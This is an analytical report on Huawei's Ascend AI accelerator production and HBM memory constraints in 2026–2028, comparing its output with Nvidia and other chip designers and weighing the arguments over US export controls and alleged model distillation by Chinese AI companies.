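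### The foreign memory is running out

Chinese companies stockpiled foreign HBM before the United States restricted it in December 2024. Patel and colleagues estimate the total at 13 million stacks, including 7 million that Samsung delivered in the month between the announcement and the date of full compliance. An Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, so 13 million would supply about 1.6 million chips.

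Epoch AI estimates how much of this Huawei had left at the start of 2026:

1. Huawei received 80% of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks.
2. By then it had made about 300,000 older 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight, which together contain 6.1 million stacks.
3. With a packaging yield of 80%, these chips used up 7.6 million stacks.
4. The remaining 2.8 million, after the same packaging losses, were enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

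Memory smuggled in 2025 left enough in the stockpile for another 150,000 accelerators, bringing the 2026 total to 430,000. The smuggling estimate is speculative. Two distributors allegedly smuggled Samsung's HBM, and Epoch AI counted their unusually high revenue as sales to China. Patel and colleagues reported that the HBM went to China attached to chips that didn't work, and believed this particular route had closed by September 2025.

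The next table shows the resulting estimate for 2026. The unit numbers come from Epoch AI, and the computing power is calculated from each chip's peak speed.

| Chip | Units | H100-equivalents | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 | Chinese, slower than HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 330,000 | Foreign stockpile |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 | Chinese HBM |
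| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About 40% of the computing power in Huawei's 2026 output therefore depends on foreign memory. Huawei can't count on most of that in 2027, because the stockpile will be gone.

### Chinese memory

CXMT used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects it to use 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% by 2028, plus all the HBM from XMC, a much smaller maker.

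Epoch AI estimates that 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM could be made in 2026. The estimate would be about four times as high, at nearly a million, if it assumed that CXMT had its year-end capacity of 30,000 wafers a month all year and ignored the roughly five months it takes to get from an HBM wafer to a finished accelerator.

The same method suggests that Huawei would have enough Chinese HBM in 2027 for roughly 800,000 chips with 96 gigabytes each, if CXMT expands steadily between the year-end figures and yields stay the same. If these chips were as fast as the 950DT, they would provide as much computing power as 400,000 H100s, slightly more than chips with foreign memory provided in 2026. Huawei could make more chips with slower memory or smuggled HBM, and fewer if each chip carries more than 96 gigabytes.

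CXMT plans to use only about 9% of its memory wafers for HBM in 2026. According to Patel and colleagues, it could make tens of millions of stacks a year with less than half of its wafers, but it lacked the equipment to convert ordinary production lines. HBM requires tools that etch tiny vertical channels through each layer of memory and others that stack the layers. CXMT could still buy leading etching tools from Japan. This equipment shortage could therefore ease faster than any other limit on Chinese production if US allies keep selling the tools.

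Huawei says the memory in its Ascend 950 chips is its own. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei designed two types, HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0, in partnership with CXMT. But Huawei has given few details about production, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Huawei will present an HBM design at a leading chip conference in February 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026), but a paper on the design won't show how many stacks CXMT or anyone else can make.

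The memory in the 950PR may not be HBM. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory sits too far from the dies for HBM. Epoch AI concludes that it is probably closer to LPDDR, the memory used in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. This choice allowed Huawei to make 750,000 more chips, but it left the 950PR with half the memory bandwidth of the 910C.

### Competing estimates of Ascend output

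Published estimates for the same year differ by a factor of four or more, partly because they do not count the same thing.

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). Three months later Patel and colleagues called the figure "significantly off the mark" and estimated 805,000. Their estimate includes chips with dies that TSMC had made. Kessler may have meant only what Huawei could produce without those dies, but he also had reason to show that the controls were working.

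Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. It planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in total, of which the 910Cs would use 1.2 million.

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that Huawei could not catch up even under deliberately generous assumptions. But later estimates matched its figure for 2025. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Feith (2026) cited much lower numbers from the Institute for Progress, which measures computing power in units of Nvidia's B300. A B300 has about 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100, so the institute's range for Huawei equals 140,000 to 360,000 H100s.

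| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, June 2025 | 200,000 | | | Ascend chips Huawei could make |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 | | All Ascends in 2025; only 910Cs with Chinese HBM in 2026 |
| Huawei's plan, reported in 2025 | About 300,000 | 600,000 | | 910Cs |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million | All chips, on generous assumptions |
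| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | | All Ascends, with memory from every source |
| Institute for Progress | | 140,000 to 360,000 | | H100-equivalents |

The 2026 estimates from Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI are closer than they appear in the table. Both groups expect enough Chinese HBM for roughly a quarter of a million chips. The 1.5 million estimate is higher because it also counts the 950PR, the remaining foreign memory and smuggling. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei used it in a chip for one part of inference.

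Huawei's revenue forecast provides a rough check on the figure of 1.5 million chips. The company expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, or $8,000 per chip if it sells that many. If a 950DT costs around $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the other chips would have to average less than $5,000. The 1.5 million figure may be somewhat too high, or Huawei may receive payment for many of the late-2026 chips in 2027.

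Huawei also reported in September that it had shipped more than 1,000 supernodes to over 370 customers, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). If all were CloudMatrix 384s, they would contain about 400,000 chips. Huawei did not say how large the supernodes were, so the true number could be much lower.

Unit counts also exaggerate Huawei's growth. The number of units nearly doubles from 2025 to 2026, but computing power rises by only about 60%, because most of the new chips are 950s.

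The council's 4 million is the only unit estimate in the table for 2027. It looks unachievable for chips with HBM, because it would require about five times as much Chinese HBM as Huawei is likely to get.

### Huawei's output beside Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's

American designers other than Nvidia widen the gap considerably. Google shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. If its shipments have grown as fast as the whole market, they will total about 7 million H100-equivalents for the year.

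Amazon's share is harder to estimate. Nvidia's chips made up two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025. If they make up the same share of 2026 production, all other designers together will make about 11.5 million H100-equivalents. Subtracting the chips from Google and the Chinese companies leaves about 3 million for Amazon, AMD and everyone else.

| Designer | Output in 2026 (million H100-equivalents) |
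|---|---|
| Nvidia | 23 |
| Google | About 7 |
| Amazon, AMD and other non-Chinese designers | About 3 |
| Huawei | 0.9 |
| Other Chinese designers | About 0.25 |

Only the figures for Nvidia and Huawei come directly from a production model, but the others would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. The Institute for Progress gives lower estimates for both Huawei and the United States, which it puts at 6.89 million B300-equivalents, or about 16 million H100s. Feith gives the resulting ratio of Huawei to the United States as 1% to 2%.

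The Council on Foreign Relations expects the total computing power of the chips Huawei makes to fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even if Huawei makes five times as many chips. It adds that a hundredfold increase would still leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. This is correct if the increase is measured from 2025, because Huawei would then make 80 million chips, twenty times the 4 million assumed for 2027, with about 40% of Nvidia's computing power.

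More memory would help Huawei less each year, because Nvidia gets more computing power out of every gigabyte. Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia and an Ascend line that uses only Chinese HBM into two factors:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total gap | About 200 times | About 100 times |

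With HBM from Chinese makers, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, while Nvidia would make nearly 100 million. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supplied, an implausible amount worth over $40 billion, it would make only 11% as many as Nvidia.

These projections leave out chips with slower memory. If Huawei kept making 750,000 of these chips a year, each as fast as the 950PR, they would add nearly 400,000 H100-equivalents annually. That would matter for inference but much less for training.

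### Who made the parts of a "domestic" chip

TSMC made many of the dies in earlier Ascend chips. Huawei obtained about 2.9 million of these dies through the Chinese company Sophgo, in breach of export controls. The analysis firm TechInsights took apart the 910C and found an older type of HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Particle News' *Teardowns find TSMC and Samsung parts in Huawei AI chips*. Both Korean companies said they had stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 export controls, but their memory could still have reached Huawei through other buyers.

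The 2.9 million dies would have been enough for every Ascend chip that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. By Patel and colleagues' figures, those chips needed about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages failed. SMIC was producing dies at the same time, so some chips contain Chinese dies and others Taiwanese ones. Without a teardown or Huawei's records, outsiders can't tell which kind a given cluster uses.

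Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026. Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 before then, probably on 910Cs. If it used 25,000 packages, they contained 200,000 HBM stacks, probably almost all made abroad. The 8,192 cards China Telecom used for Xing4.1-Preview contained about 65,000 more stacks.

Both companies can repeat runs of that size on the same clusters, but neither run shows that Huawei could supply a second cluster after the foreign parts run out. The table shows how much evidence a large training run on each chip would provide about future supply.

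| Chip | Dies | Memory | Evidence about future supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910C from 2025 | TSMC or SMIC | Samsung or SK Hynix | Very little |
| 910C from late 2026 | Probably SMIC | Remaining foreign stock | Some for dies, none for memory |
| 950PR | Mainly SMIC | Chinese, slower than HBM | Some, though Huawei designed the chip for inference |
| 950DT | Mainly SMIC | Chinese or smuggled HBM | Strong, if the HBM is Chinese |

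Even a 950DT with Chinese HBM would depend on foreign chipmaking equipment. One older lithography machine that ASML may still sell to China can produce 7-nanometre chips, according to Patel and colleagues.

Huawei is unlikely to have many 950DTs to spare. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 in a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models. That is half of the 950DTs Huawei is estimated to make in 2026. Huawei raised the chip's price by 60% and told customers that components were scarce.

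### Huawei's roadmap

In September 2025, Huawei published its first long-range plan for Ascend chips and said it would build large systems with the manufacturing processes "practically available to the Chinese mainland". On 17 September 2026, it brought part of the plan forward.

| Chip | Planned release |
|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 |
| Ascend 950DT | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Ascend 960DT | First quarter of 2027 |
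| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 |
| Ascend 990 | 2030 |

*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the 960DT, the version for training, will arrive three quarters earlier than planned. At the event where it announced this change, Huawei admitted that it could not keep up with demand. The earlier release doesn't solve that problem, because the 960DT will probably need the same scarce HBM as the 950DT, which it follows by only a few months.

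Huawei originally promised to double performance with each generation. Its new plan aims for the 970 to have seven times the performance of the 950, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Part of the increase comes from designing the chips for number formats with fewer bits, so developers who train with 16-bit numbers would gain less than sevenfold.

Most of the rest has to come from more silicon in each package. Epoch AI expects the 960 to use the same SMIC process as the 950, and the 970 to use one that is only about 20% denser. A package with twice as much silicon uses twice as many working dies, so it doesn't increase the computing power SMIC's wafers provide. It can still increase Huawei's total output if memory is the tighter limit and the new chip does more computing per gigabyte.

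From 2030, Huawei plans to stack two layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips because small dies are less likely to contain defects. If 70% of phone dies work, about half of all pairs would work, compared with roughly 1% of pairs of 800-square-millimetre dies. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship stacked chips made with a much denser process in 2028.

Huawei's largest planned systems can link up to a million processors, according to AsiaOne. That is the maximum the network design supports. Filling one such system would take two thirds of the Ascend chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

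### The other Chinese designers

Huawei's competitors make less than a quarter of China's domestic computing power between them, and some reportedly relied on TSMC until the November rule.

Memory limits Cambricon, Biren, Alibaba and Baidu even more than it limits Huawei. If Huawei takes 75% of CXMT's HBM, the rest is enough for about 70,000 chips with 96 gigabytes each in 2026. The four companies would have to share that supply with all other buyers, although they may also hold some stockpiled foreign HBM.

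**Cambricon** is probably the strongest of the group. Its chips are popular with Chinese companies, especially ByteDance, and it could get more of SMIC's capacity if Huawei moves production to its own factories, according to Patel and colleagues. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Cambricon and Huawei to gain the most as Chinese buyers turn away from Nvidia and AMD. But Chinese chipmakers could supply 90% of the domestic market without making many chips if foreign companies can hardly sell there.

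Chips from Alibaba's **T-Head** average about 15% of an H100's peak speed, and **Hygon's** K100 reaches about 20%. **Baidu** is also increasing production of its own chips, which adds to the competition for CXMT's memory.

**Moore Threads, Biren, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX** design chips but own no factories. The November rule makes it harder for them to use foreign foundries and packaging companies, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*. Within a week of the rule taking effect, shares in Biren, MetaX and Iluvatar fell to their lowest since listing.

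The companies offered reassurances, some more specific than others. Biren said it had already replaced the affected components and services, and it reportedly buys manufacturing and packaging in China. Iluvatar mentioned partnerships with Chinese suppliers. Enflame, another designer, said it was working with Chinese partners to develop chips using a domestic supply chain, which doesn't show that it is producing such chips.

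SMIC probably has enough capacity for these companies if they stay small. Making 250,000 H100-equivalents a year with the Ascend 950's die size and yield would take fewer than 2,000 wafers a month. But a company that designed its chip for TSMC would first have to adapt it to SMIC's process and test it. Even if the finished design were ready in December 2026, the first chips would arrive in about August 2027, given an eight-month production cycle.

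## What a confirmed training run would change

If a developer proved that it had pre-trained a large model from scratch on domestic chips, China would still have the same number of chips as before the run. The run could affect the balance of computing power only through what engineers learned from it and how companies and governments responded.

### What else the chips could have done

A cluster can't devote all its chips to training and serve users at the same time. Inference takes about a third as much arithmetic per token as training, so Meituan could have used the arithmetic that trained LongCat-2.0 on 35 trillion tokens to process about 105 trillion tokens for users of a model of the same size. The real figure would be lower, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

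Meituan's training run used only a small share of China's computing power. If each of Meituan's accelerators was a single die, together they had the peak speed of 19,000 H100s. Using them for five weeks took about 0.2% of what China's roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents of domestic chips could do in a year. The run took a much larger share of the developer's own computing power, since Meituan may have no other cluster of that size.

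### Better software compared with more chips

A run can make existing chips more useful if it leads to software that raises utilisation.

At 10% utilisation, a company with 100,000 Ascend 910C cards gets 7.5 × 10¹⁸ useful FLOP per second and needs about 15 days for a training run the size of LongCat-2.0's. At 20%, it needs about 8 days. Buying another 100,000 cards would also halve the time, but would require more dies, memory and electricity.

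The comparison is more complicated for a whole country. The next table shows a scenario in which China starts with 0.9 million H100-equivalents of domestic chips and Chinese companies make another 1.1 million during the year, close to the estimates for 2026. Utilisation starts at 10%. The fourth column gives the number of H100s that would do the same work at full peak speed.

| Scenario | Chips at year end (million H100-equivalents) | Average utilisation | Useful computing power (million) | Gain |
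|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.0 | 10% | 0.20 | |
| Output doubles | 3.1 | 10% | 0.31 | 55% |
| Utilisation doubles on every chip | 2.0 | 20% | 0.40 | 100% |
| Utilisation doubles only on the 30% of chips that train models | 2.0 | 13% | 0.26 | 30% |

Doubling utilisation on every chip helps more than doubling output because it also improves the chips from earlier years. But better training software does little for chips that serve users, so it would match the gain from doubling output only if 55% of domestic chips train models. The 30% in the table is an assumption, but the true share is probably well below 55%, because many Chinese developers use domestic chips only for inference and Huawei optimised half of its 2026 units for inference.

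Utilisation also has a ceiling. Doubling it twice from 10% gives 40%, about what Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, and a third doubling, to 80%, is out of reach. Chip output, by contrast, can keep doubling as long as factories get more machines and memory.

The gain spreads only if other developers can use the software, since improvements that a developer keeps private help only its own cluster. The SLAI T-Rex team trained DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, with two software packages for Ascend, MindSpeed and TorchTitan-NPU. According to *SLAI T-Rex*, both used the same training objective, monitoring and tests, so a later team can choose whichever suits its system.

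American developers can improve their software too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a utilisation of 21% on Nvidia's B300 when training was running steadily, but an average of only 18%, because the system took time to return to full speed after each restart. An Ascend cluster that lost the same proportion would achieve 17% instead of 20%. If China doubled the useful speed of all its domestic chips while American chips stayed at the level of DeepSeek's H800s, the US lead in useful speed would fall from about 10:1 to about 7.5:1. If both countries doubled the useful speed of all their chips, the lead would stay at about 10:1.

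### Freeing Nvidia chips for other work

Chinese companies have found training the hardest stage to move off Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. A company that succeeds can use its Nvidia chips for something else. At the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s, about 9,700 of them would have matched Meituan's cluster, so a run like LongCat-2.0 could free roughly that many.

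The exchange may be a poor one, however. Generating answers depends heavily on memory bandwidth, in which a 910C package nearly equals an H800. In training, it does only about 40% as much work. If a company moved 25,000 910Cs from inference to training and replaced them with 9,700 H800s, it would lose about 60% of the bandwidth it had for serving users:

9,700 × 3.35 ÷ (25,000 × 3.2) ≈ 0.41

Less mature software also slows Ascend chips in inference, so the actual loss would be smaller, but a company with both kinds of chip would normally do better to train on Nvidia's and serve users on Ascend. A large training run on Ascend chips suggests that the developer could not get enough Nvidia chips, or that it was willing to accept the loss to gain experience with Ascend.

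### More orders for domestic chips

Proof that a chip can train a large model makes that chip a safer purchase, and the market for it is large. Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to an analyst at Hutong Research cited by Kok and colleagues, who said Chinese chipmakers would have "a huge gap to fill" if Nvidia's H20 and H200 disappeared altogether.

Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT. At that price, an order for 25,000 cards would bring Huawei $500 million, about 4% of the revenue it expects from AI chips in 2026. Huawei could spend part of the money from the order on designing the next generation of chips or equipping its own factories.

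But more orders don't quickly lead to more chips when SMIC is near full capacity and HBM is scarce. At first, they mostly raise prices and lengthen waiting times, and buyers who can't wait may turn to Huawei's competitors.

### Weakening the threat of a cut-off

A threat to stop selling chips is weaker when the buyer needs them less. Tan Kong Yam, an economist in Singapore, told Kok and colleagues that China could not depend on "the goodwill of individual American corporate leaders". A confirmed training run would give Chinese officials a reason to believe that losing American chips would slow the training of large models but not end it. They could then refuse a sale or hold out for better terms with less risk.

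The threat was still strong in November 2026, almost five months after Meituan's announcement. Tencent and Alibaba warned investors about the new rule on remote access. Bankers stopped work on a proposed $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. The Maybank analyst Kok and colleagues interviewed expected the development of new models to slow significantly. These reactions would be hard to explain if companies could easily replace the lost capacity with domestic chips.

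A run on 910Cs does even less to protect Huawei against being cut off from memory or chipmaking tools, because Huawei made those chips largely from foreign parts it already had.

### The largest run without new foreign supplies

If Meituan's account is right, China can carry out a training run of at least 10²⁵ FLOP without importing another chip, as long as the existing clusters keep working. A failed attempt by another developer would not lower that minimum. Meituan's run doesn't show what China could do with chips made entirely from Chinese dies and memory, and no developer had documented a comparable run on such chips by early December 2026.

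The true limit is probably much higher. At the 18% utilisation that Meituan seems to have achieved, Huawei's data centre at Horinger could perform about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, eleven times what LongCat-2.0 required. But larger clusters are harder to run, so a site's capacity is weaker evidence than a finished run.

### Why a model's quality is poor evidence of computing power

A model's quality depends on data and training methods as well as computing power. A strong model is therefore unreliable evidence that its developer has a lot of computing power, or that computing power no longer matters, though observers often infer one or the other. If a new method gives the same result with a third of the computation, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP will match an older one that took 3 × 10²⁵. Someone who judged only by quality would overestimate the developer's computing power threefold.

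Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the House science committee that good models still required large numbers of advanced chips, contrary to what many commentators had concluded from DeepSeek-V3. The model's widely quoted cost of $5.576 million is 2.788 million hours on H800s multiplied by $2 an hour. It covers only the successful final run and leaves out hundreds of earlier experiments. Allen saw some merit, however, in the argument that US export controls had failed to restrain China's AI sector.

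CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* says DeepSeek combined real technical breakthroughs with methods that American companies already knew. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) says a chip shortage probably encouraged many of the efficient methods that Chinese developers publish. American companies can also use published methods, and they have far more chips to run them on. Such methods can therefore improve Chinese models a great deal without reducing the US lead in computing power.

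### Distillation and the US accusations

Distillation means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Suppose a developer wants its model to solve hard programming problems. The developer can have the model make many attempts at each problem and reward the few that succeed, which takes a lot of computation. Or it can train the model on worked solutions from a stronger model, which avoids most of the failed attempts.

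On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They alleged, for example, that Moonshot had used a significant amount of output from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also alleged that the companies had used a grey market of intermediaries to get around restrictions on users in China.

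The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique but object that the companies broke the American developers' terms of use and extracted restricted capabilities. They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and say it greatly reduced the time and money needed to train a frontier model. They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

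The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after DeepSeek first released V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models and given the wrong period.

China's foreign ministry urged the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance and called for cooperation. The denial was general, and four of the accused companies did not immediately respond to questions.

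A copy of one model tends to lag behind the original, but a developer that successfully combined the best abilities of several American models, and added its own training, could overtake each of them on some tasks. The agencies said that Chinese companies tried to combine models' abilities in this way. This possibility weakens the claim by the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on the day of the accusations, that China could "never get ahead" because its companies distilled American models.

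Distillation can greatly improve a model while adding little to its training compute. Ten billion distilled tokens would be only 0.03% of LongCat-2.0's training data and, if processed once, the same share of its training compute. Calculations based on tokens, active parameters and chips therefore remain valid for a distilled model, but its benchmark scores become even less useful as evidence about hardware.

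Neither Meituan nor China Telecom was among the six companies accused, so the accusations are not evidence that LongCat-2.0 or Xing4.1-Preview owes its quality to distillation. However, any developer can absorb some output from American models indirectly by training on text from another Chinese model.

### The argument that controls backfire

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that export controls give Huawei a protected home market. Huawei can use the revenue to expand production and improve its chips, while Chinese developers write their software for Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's CUDA platform. It can then sell the chips and software together abroad. Huang compares this to 5G mobile networks, where Huawei became one of the world's leading equipment suppliers. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he said in remarks prepared for a House interview on 1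 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

Two days later, Huang (2026) told the Senate in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that the United States was best served if the world built its AI infrastructure on American technology. He also said the United States should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. His position is compatible with keeping the newest chips out of China and selling older ones there.

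Several analysts agree that restrictions increase China's motivation to develop its own chips. Kok and colleagues write that the November rule is turning domestic chips from a back-up plan into a priority. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst cited by Tao, said a long halt in H200 sales could speed up the move to domestic chips. Hugging Face found that the controls coincided with faster Chinese chip production, but this does not show how much of the increase they caused. China had already set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, eight years before the first controls on AI chips.

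Beijing itself also protects Huawei's market. Nvidia reported that Chinese restrictions had prevented it from selling all the H200s its American licences covered. Shipments to Chinese customers made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to late July, and more American licences would not have changed that. Since Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, taking customers from Nvidia brings Huawei more money sooner than it brings China more chips.

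We can use the November rule to estimate roughly how much extra production China would need for the controls to backfire. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress projected that Chinese companies' rented capacity would grow by 1.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027. If the rule prevented all of that growth, Chinese designers would have to make 1.8 million more H100-equivalents that year than they would have without it, compared with the 1.1 million or so they are expected to make in all of 2026. BIS may license some of the rentals, which would reduce the loss. A backfire is easier to imagine over ten years, because extra factories and engineers would add to China's output every year.

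### The argument that controls work

Supporters of the controls reply that Chinese companies can make good chips and train good models on them, but that the United States keeps its lead as long as those companies can't make many chips. Measured in computing power, Huawei's 2026 output is about 4% of Nvidia's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July: "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China." Amodei and Huang both have commercial interests here, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell to them.

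Members of both parties in Congress support the controls. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said the "door must be slammed shut" on chips going to China, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's leading Democrat, accused Huang of putting profits before national security. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January.

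Some Chinese experts also expect the shortage to have lasting effects. Tao cites a CNBC report that the gap between leading American and Chinese models could widen through 2027 because of limits on chips and distillation. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms expert, told Tao that the gap "could persist for quite some time" and pointed to the high cost of large training clusters. But he expected China to do at least as well as the United States in making AI affordable for everyday use.

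The best objection to this argument is that Chinese models have kept getting closer to American ones, as Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) notes. Distillation, efficient methods, smuggling and rented chips can all help explain this. The controls can still succeed in limiting how many large models China trains and how many users it serves, even while its best models improve. But a large lead in chips may not be enough if the goal is to keep those models far behind. CSIS attributes DeepSeek's success partly to flaws in earlier versions of the controls and concludes that better ones can still play a critical role.

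Military use is often part of the case for controls, but few details about it are public. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a Fortune opinion article, reports that US regulators cleared almost 900,000 advanced chips for sale to China. The approved buyers included the carmaker BYD and the internet companies Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba, all of which are on the Pentagon's list of companies with ties to the Chinese military. Being on the list doesn't show that the military uses a company's AI chips, and a commercial training run such as LongCat-2.0 isn't evidence either way.

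### The argument about memory and tools

A third view is that controls on finished chips matter less than controls on the parts and machines needed to make them. Patel and colleagues identified HBM as the bottleneck in Ascend production, while Xiang named the most advanced lithography machines. Based on the figures in the previous section, Chinese HBM would allow Huawei to make about 280,000 more H100-equivalents in 2027 than in 2026. Blocking the tools behind that expansion would deprive China of that much computing power every year, while blocking the sale of 280,000 H200s would do so only once.

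Finished chips can still matter more in the short term. The 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong equal about two years of that additional output, and companies could install them within months. Controls on tools also need cooperation from Japan and the Netherlands, and they may backfire in the same way as controls on chips, by bringing customers to Chinese toolmakers such as NAURA. By late November, Washington was reportedly considering further limits on chipmaking equipment and AI memory.

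A confirmed run on domestic chips makes this third view more persuasive. It shows that Chinese engineers can overcome the software problems. The supply of parts is then the main obstacle, so that is where controls can still have a large effect.

### What each side predicted

| Earlier claim | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Huang, May 2025: controls had strengthened Chinese competitors and closed a $50 billion market to American companies | Huawei expected $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, but Beijing was also keeping Nvidia's chips out |
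| Kessler, June 2025: Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year | Later estimates were about 800,000, many with dies from TSMC |
| Council on Foreign Relations: Huawei's output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027 | About 4% in 2026, by Epoch AI's estimates |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025: a lack of HBM would limit Ascend production | Largely correct, but Huawei avoided part of the limit by using slower memory in the 950PR |

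Huang had also said confidently that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China and that China was not training weapons on American chips, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). But he told the Senate in December that he believed smuggling was taking place. This damages his credibility on how well the controls work, but not his argument about Huawei's protected market.

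The predictions about Huawei are mostly compatible. Huawei's AI chip business has grown quickly, as Huang expected, and its output has stayed small compared with Nvidia's, as supporters of the controls expected. It is still unclear how much of Huawei's growth would have happened without the controls. Meituan reportedly began working with Chinese chips in 2023, the year after the first controls on AI chips, which fits Huang's account. But Beijing was also encouraging companies to buy Chinese technology at the time, and Meituan has not said publicly whether it would have trained LongCat-2.0 on Nvidia chips if it could have bought enough of them.

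## Which observations would show that the balance is shifting

Most of the news of 2026 fits both sides' predictions, so judging whether China is catching up requires observations that are much more likely if it is than if it isn't.

### How to weigh an observation

Suppose we say the balance is shifting if China is on course to raise its share of the world's AI computing power from about 10% to at least 15% by the end of 2028. To do this, China would have to add well over 10% of the world's new capacity. In 2026 it will probably add about 5% of new capacity, or 1.7 million of 32 million H100-equivalents, so its share is falling.

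Chinese industry data reported by Chi and Xu don't show a shift either. In those data, China's AI computing power was 2,592 exaFLOP per second at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year. That is about 2.5-fold growth, slightly less than the 2.6-fold growth in the world's stock.

The likelihood ratio measures how much an observation should change a reader's mind:

likelihood ratio = probability of the observation if the balance is shifting ÷ probability if it is not

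new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A reader who gives a shift a 20% chance starts with odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The probabilities in the next table are invented to illustrate the method.

| Observation | Probability if shifting | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a shift afterwards |
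|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 50,000-card training run | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 23% |
| Three leading laboratories choose domestic chips while Nvidia's are on offer | 40% | 8% | 5 | 56% |
| The same three use domestic chips because they can't get Nvidia's | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 25% |

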